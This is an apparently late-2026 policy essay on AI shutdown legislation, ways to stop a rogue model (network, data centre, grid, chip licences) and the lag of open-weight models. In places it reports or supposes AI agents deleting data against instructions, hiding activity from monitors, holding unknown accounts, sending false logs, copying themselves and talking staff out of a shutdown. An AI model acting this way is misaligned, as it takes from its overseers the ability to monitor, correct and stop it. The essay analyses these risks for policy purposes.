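Three of the four kinds of incident have no minimum harm. Take the agent that deleted the database in April. Its replies afterwards suggest that it was trying to fix a login problem and ignored its instructions. Whether that was an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context" is anyone's guess, and if it was, the Secretary could in principle act against a model with hundreds of millions of users because of one company's lost data. Small acts of concealment could also swamp the reporting system. If a model handles 100 million tasks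 a day and hides something from a monitor in one out of every million, its developer would have 100 incidents to report daily. (Both figures are invented.)

Lieu replies that the response is graduated "by design", with restrictions first and shutdown as a last resort. But although the text requires an order to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, it does not require the Secretary to try milder measures first or to weigh the harm that the order itself would do. The text lists disruption to critical infrastructure as something to consider when writing the rules, but does not repeat this in the section on emergency orders. If hospitals across the country ordered drugs through agents built on one model, an order could be proportionate to the incident and still leave wards without saline.

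Conservative critics worry more about the government. Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, because the Secretary would need a qualifying incident, have to consult two other officials and report to Congress, and face review in court. But the bill's vague definitions make it easier to find such an incident, and it sets no expiry date for an order and lists nothing a company could do to have one lifted. California's rules for driverless cars are better on this last point, because the regulator must end an emergency restriction once the company's evidence satisfies it. This weakness in the bill is serious after June, when many people suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic, but it would be easy to fix.

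In their broadest reply, the sponsors compare the bill's controls to brakes. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill. Lieu makes the same comparison, adding that factories, subways and jet skis have emergency switches and that federal agencies already pull contaminated food and hazardous toys from the market. These are good arguments for making companies build the controls, but weaker ones for giving the government power to use them. A food recall removes one product and leaves the shops open, while a model may be running inside thousands of other organisations' products.

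According to the bill's sponsors, 86% of voters support requiring companies to maintain a guaranteed shutdown capability. That requirement is the less controversial half of the bill, and the figure does not show how many voters would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security with the power to order a shutdown.

### California's earlier attempt

In August 2024, two years before Lieu's bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required an off switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law without that requirement.

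| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing |
| Companies | No revenue test | Strictest duties at over $500 million in total revenue | At least $500 million in revenue from the system |
| Ability to shut down | Before training begins | Not required | For systems already on sale and earning |
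| Direct power to order a shutdown | None, though the state could sue | None | Secretary of Homeland Security |

SB 1047 would have dealt better with a case like July. It would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down in place before they began training it, so the duty would have covered research models and internal tests. The duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, which answered some of the complaints from people who publish open weights. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

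Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's disclosure supports him, since most of this year's Claude models would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold even though they are not small, specialised systems. But if the threshold was too high, that is a reason to lower it, not to let developers train models they cannot switch off.

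SB 53 offers a simple fix for the federal bill's revenue test. It counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates from the previous year, so a high-revenue company's new model faces the strictest duties from the day it is released.

A British amendment instead concerns shutting down data centres. A data centre's operator can stop the machines without the developer's help, which would matter if the developer refused or had lost control of the model. But a shutdown could also cut off access to other data in the building, such as a hospital's patient records, and it would not stop any copy of the model running abroad. The House bill's approach is more precise, but it depends on the company being willing and able to obey.

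### Where Congress stands

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In August, Lieu said in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that Congress should pass it in 2026. He now wants a vote in the short session before the new Congress begins in January. Without one, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

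A similar bill was blocked in the Senate. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would make developers build in a shutdown mechanism. In mid-September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, sides with Paul, who wanted a better understanding of AI regulation before Congress acted. Lieu's argument against such caution is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The events of June support him, although a hurried bill can also write the wrong procedure into law.

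Two other Senate proposals were under discussion that week, a ban on artificial superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a bipartisan safety bill from Josh Hawley. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected none of the proposals to advance. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and the break-in at Hugging Face had apparently not been enough to make the Senate act.

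Congress could also make it harder for states to act. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That list does not include shutdown controls, but a state law modelled on Lieu's bill would lose its reporting duty, and officials can make little use of a shutdown power if they don't hear about incidents. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed on 19 November to let states keep stronger protections, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that stops states from going further, and he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

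## Stopping a model its developer no longer controls

The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official order a company to shut down its own model, which helps only if the company still can. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider what American authorities could do if it can't, and conclude that officials could not quickly and legally cut off the electricity. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to stop, because there may be thousands of copies and no list of where they are.

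### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

The Brown paper lists the possible responses to an out-of-control system in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
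| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its logins | Developer, cloud provider | It has logins or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
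| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect the site from the internet | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

A hospital would normally stop a misbehaving purchasing agent at step 2 by revoking its login. But according to Colgan and colleagues, AI agents have already acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about, and there are signs from testing that some can evade monitoring.

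The later steps also depend on the system staying where it is. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A model with 1.1 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 550 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in 550 × 8 / 10 = 440 seconds, or a little over seven minutes. In July, OpenAI needed about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests. The agent would still need suitable machines to run the copy on, and those are much harder to get than bandwidth.

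### When the first steps fail together

To illustrate the problem, Colgan and colleagues describe a system that is only moderately dangerous. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build, but gives the original developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting money from them. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

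The danger is deliberately moderate, because the law matters most in this middle range. Officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, but they are less likely to do so for a criminal nuisance, however serious.

Grid disconnection matters if the developer won't act, can't act, has lost its controls to the system, or takes too long to agree with others that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause any of these failures itself by deceiving, threatening or dissuading the people in charge of a shutdown.

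A long ladder of steps gives less protection if one system can defeat them all than if the steps fail independently. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the six steps fails in one incident out of five. If the failures were independent, all six would fail together in one incident out of 5^6, or 15,625. But if one incident in 100 involves a system that can defeat every step, all six will fail together in at least one incident in 100, more than 150 times as often.

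Nobody has tested whether an AI system could talk trained emergency staff out of a shutdown. A security team facing an alarm would have more reason to be suspicious than most participants in the persuasion experiments. But OpenAI's staff let the agents' test continue on 27 June without any agent arguing for it, so a system might not need to be very persuasive.

An automatic stop would remove that opportunity. OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An agent can't argue with a timer, but it might interfere with the software the timer controls, so the stop would have to run on equipment the agent can't reach.

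### Why cutting the power is slow and unreliable

American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting a building because its computers are harming people elsewhere, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. If private companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A judge might eventually order a disconnection, but by then the AI agent could have copied itself.

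The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but a recent ruling makes it risky to use them broadly. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected an Energy Department order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the court's warning that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions". The case concerned keeping a power plant open, so it does not settle whether officials could cut off a customer. A utility might obey a legally doubtful order anyway, as Anthropic did in June. But obeying would also cut off every other business in the building, so the utility might reasonably want a judge's order first.

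Even a lawful disconnection from the grid might not stop the machines. The Brown paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, describes three occasions when data centres in Virginia suddenly switched to backup power. The largest was on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a power line out of service. Data centres reacted to the brief disturbance by disconnecting themselves, which moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to on-site generators. About 1,500 megawatts moved in each of the earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025.

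Data centres are built to keep running on backup power, and officials sometimes rely on this. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October the federal government issued an emergency order authorising a distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies to prevent blackouts. The order would relieve the grid while the computers carried on working.

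Disconnecting many data centres at once could also harm other electricity users. When demand drops suddenly, voltage and frequency rise, which can damage equipment and cause further failures. The July event did not seriously affect reliability, and PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes. But NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, written after the 2024 event, warns grid operators to prepare for similar losses of demand. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is now writing binding rules for large computing sites. Those rules will probably require data centres to stay connected through minor faults, which helps the grid but doesn't give anyone a way to stop the computers.

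A power cut would work only if someone also shut off the generators. Anyone with that much access to the site could probably switch off the servers directly, which is step 4 of the ladder. Officials would therefore gain more from a fast, tested way to reach data-centre operators than from a new power over utilities. They would also need to know which data centre to call. Colgan and colleagues warn that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

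### Preparing before control is lost

The Brown paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. A year before the Hugging Face break-in, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking.

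Both weaknesses mattered in July. OpenAI's staff had an alert but no rule requiring them to treat it as an emergency, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, while governments should consider compulsory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and keep track of computing resources. Practice is probably the cheapest of these measures and could begin without a new law. For example, a developer, a cloud company and a data-centre operator could practise stopping a harmless test program on a Saturday night, which would quickly reveal any missing phone numbers or expired passwords.

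Government officials need practice too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a broader framework for responding after loss of control, since most existing work is about preventing it. The framework covers containing and neutralising the system, and making infrastructure and institutions robust enough to limit the damage.

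*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines last-resort options for stopping a dangerous system that has already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and deploying specialised AI against the system. The first two could do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect, including hospital patients, so they are a poor substitute for acting earlier.

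### Putting the switch in the chip

Some researchers want to build control into the processors that run AI models. Gruetzemacher's framework includes such hardware authorisation, along with ways to shut machines down rapidly. In one common design, a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence. The manufacturer puts a public key in the chip, which lets the chip check digital signatures but not create them. The holder of the matching private key signs a licence for that particular chip to run until a certain date or for a certain number of calculations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another.

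An official could stop a system by refusing to renew its chips' licences, without the developer's help and even if the chips were switched to backup power. This could still be slow. If licences last 30 days and an emergency begins at a random point in the cycle, the chips will run for another 15 days on average. Daily licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a day-long failure at the licensing office could then stop every chip that depended on it, including those running a hospital's drug orders.

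The manufacturer or a government agency could hold the private key, or several bodies could share the authority to sign. If each renewal required signatures from any three of five holders, a thief would need three keys to forge a licence, and a chip would stop only if three holders refused to sign. That would protect users from a single hostile official, but foreign buyers might still object if all five holders were American.

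Congress has been considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where advanced chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company and "ping-based" checks.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer. The check depends on the chip's identity key staying secret, because otherwise another machine could answer for it.

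The technology already exists. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own optional location software. The bill has moved more slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, the Senate's leaders were expected to add it to the annual defence bill, though much was still uncertain (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

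Location checks could help find the hardware, which is one of the problems discussed in the Brown paper. They would not show which model a chip was running or stop that model.

Nvidia opposes compulsory kill switches in chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and called such features a gift to hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar case against kill switches in AI systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping-based location checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips, because officials could worry less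 about smuggling.

Nvidia's objection is strong against a licensing switch, because someone who stole the keys could keep a dangerous system running, and someone who blocked renewals could disable thousands of data centres. The objection is weaker against a location check, because a server that can only time the chip's replies cannot turn the chip off. Any added code can contain flaws, which is a reason to test it carefully and keep it separate from the controls that run the chip.

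A switch would also take time to have much effect. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, additions to the world's AI computing capacity double about every nine months. If that continued, every new chip had a switch, and nobody retired old chips, about half of all capacity would have a switch after nine months and three quarters after eighteen. The older chips would still be able to run every model that exists today.

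### What remains possible with open weights

Once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the European Union can recall every copy, because nobody knows where they all are. Companies and governments can still make the model harder to find and harder to run on a large scale.

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model from their listings. This makes the model harder for new users to find and may stop casual misuse, but determined users can get a copy from someone else. Delisting works best in the first few hours, before many people have downloaded the weights.

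Governments can also put pressure on companies that host open-weight models for customers, which could affect many users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Most businesses would probably rather switch models than buy and run their own servers, so a ban on hosting a model would remove it from much of the economy. The ban would do little to stop criminals who run the model on their own hardware.

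Limits on large-scale computing could restrict how many copies of a model someone runs. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, so a compact version would fit on a single server with eight H100 chips and 640 gigabytes of total chip memory. Regulators could not practically find every server of that size. Running thousands of agents at once takes far more hardware, and the people who rent it out are easier to regulate. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American rules could therefore reach most of the world's capacity, but a group trying to avoid them could still rent plenty elsewhere.

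### How long a limit on closed models can hold

A limit that applies only to closed models is effective only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that delay from scores for general ability. For each open-weight model, it measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score to the day its weights became public. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison of hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also gives estimates for hacking, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of task length.

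| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Best available | 4–7 months in July, and broadly similar since |

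Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model on Raschka's measure. Its lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it has increased since the model's release.

How long a limit could last depends on its threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 on 1 September, and Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so a limit that started at 337 would have held for 64 days. Fable 5 had already reached 323 on 9 June, so a limit that started there could have held for as long as 148 days before Kimi passed it.

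AISI found that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at hacking three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest. The American government restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June. Even if it had never lifted that restriction, people could have downloaded a model with comparable hacking ability 145 days later, but without the protections that Anthropic can put around a hosted model.

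Officials need part of the same period to act. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. If officials had started writing rules on the day Fable 5.1 came out and taken 90 days, they would have finished almost four weeks after Kimi's release, so limits on closed models have to be in place before the models are ready for release.

The gap between open and closed models could also shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months puts closed models 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings ahead. Open models gain on them by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings a month, so at those rates they would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile, and AISI's latest results suggest that the gap in hacking ability has held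 roughly steady.

All these figures depend on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of benchmarks can't fairly compare models across several years. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Comparing public models is right for a rule about public release, but for a rule about internal testing it could understate how far ahead the leading companies are.

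A limit that lasts three to seven months can still be useful, because defenders can use that time to fix software. AISI describes the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without safeguards. Defenders may have to work faster than they are used to, however. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

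The lag also matters much less for rules about how organisations use AI. A rule that hospitals may not let any agent sign a large contract alone applies to a downloaded copy of Kimi as much as to Claude. Such a rule doesn't restrain criminals, but it can still limit agents' authority in ordinary organisations after open-weight models have caught up.

### The case for releasing weights

Open weights have substantial benefits. It sometimes helps that developers can't recall them, because a hospital with its own copy would keep the model through a sudden withdrawal like the one in June. The hospital can also keep patient records on its own computers. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in.

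Mozilla gives examples of work that commercial developers might never have done. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants offline. AISI also counts open collaboration and some kinds of AI safety research among the benefits.

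Mozilla's broader argument is that relying only on hosted models would let a few companies control what everyone else can use. This concern applies especially to who can withdraw a model. If Washington could remove every advanced model in an evening, the world would be safer from some dangers but more vulnerable to a bad government. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

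The security argument has become harder for supporters of open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders the issue after a run of serious software vulnerabilities in October, when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize". Lambert also sees signs that defenders are putting more people and money into repairs. Open models can help with that work, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

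Many of the benefits of AI do not require the newest and most capable model. A model that diagnoses cassava disease can run on a phone, and most of a hospital's ordering is routine. The case for immediate release is weakest when a new model is much better at hacking than earlier ones, because a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare and most users would lose little by waiting. But one developer's delay gives defenders that time only if other developers with comparable models also wait.
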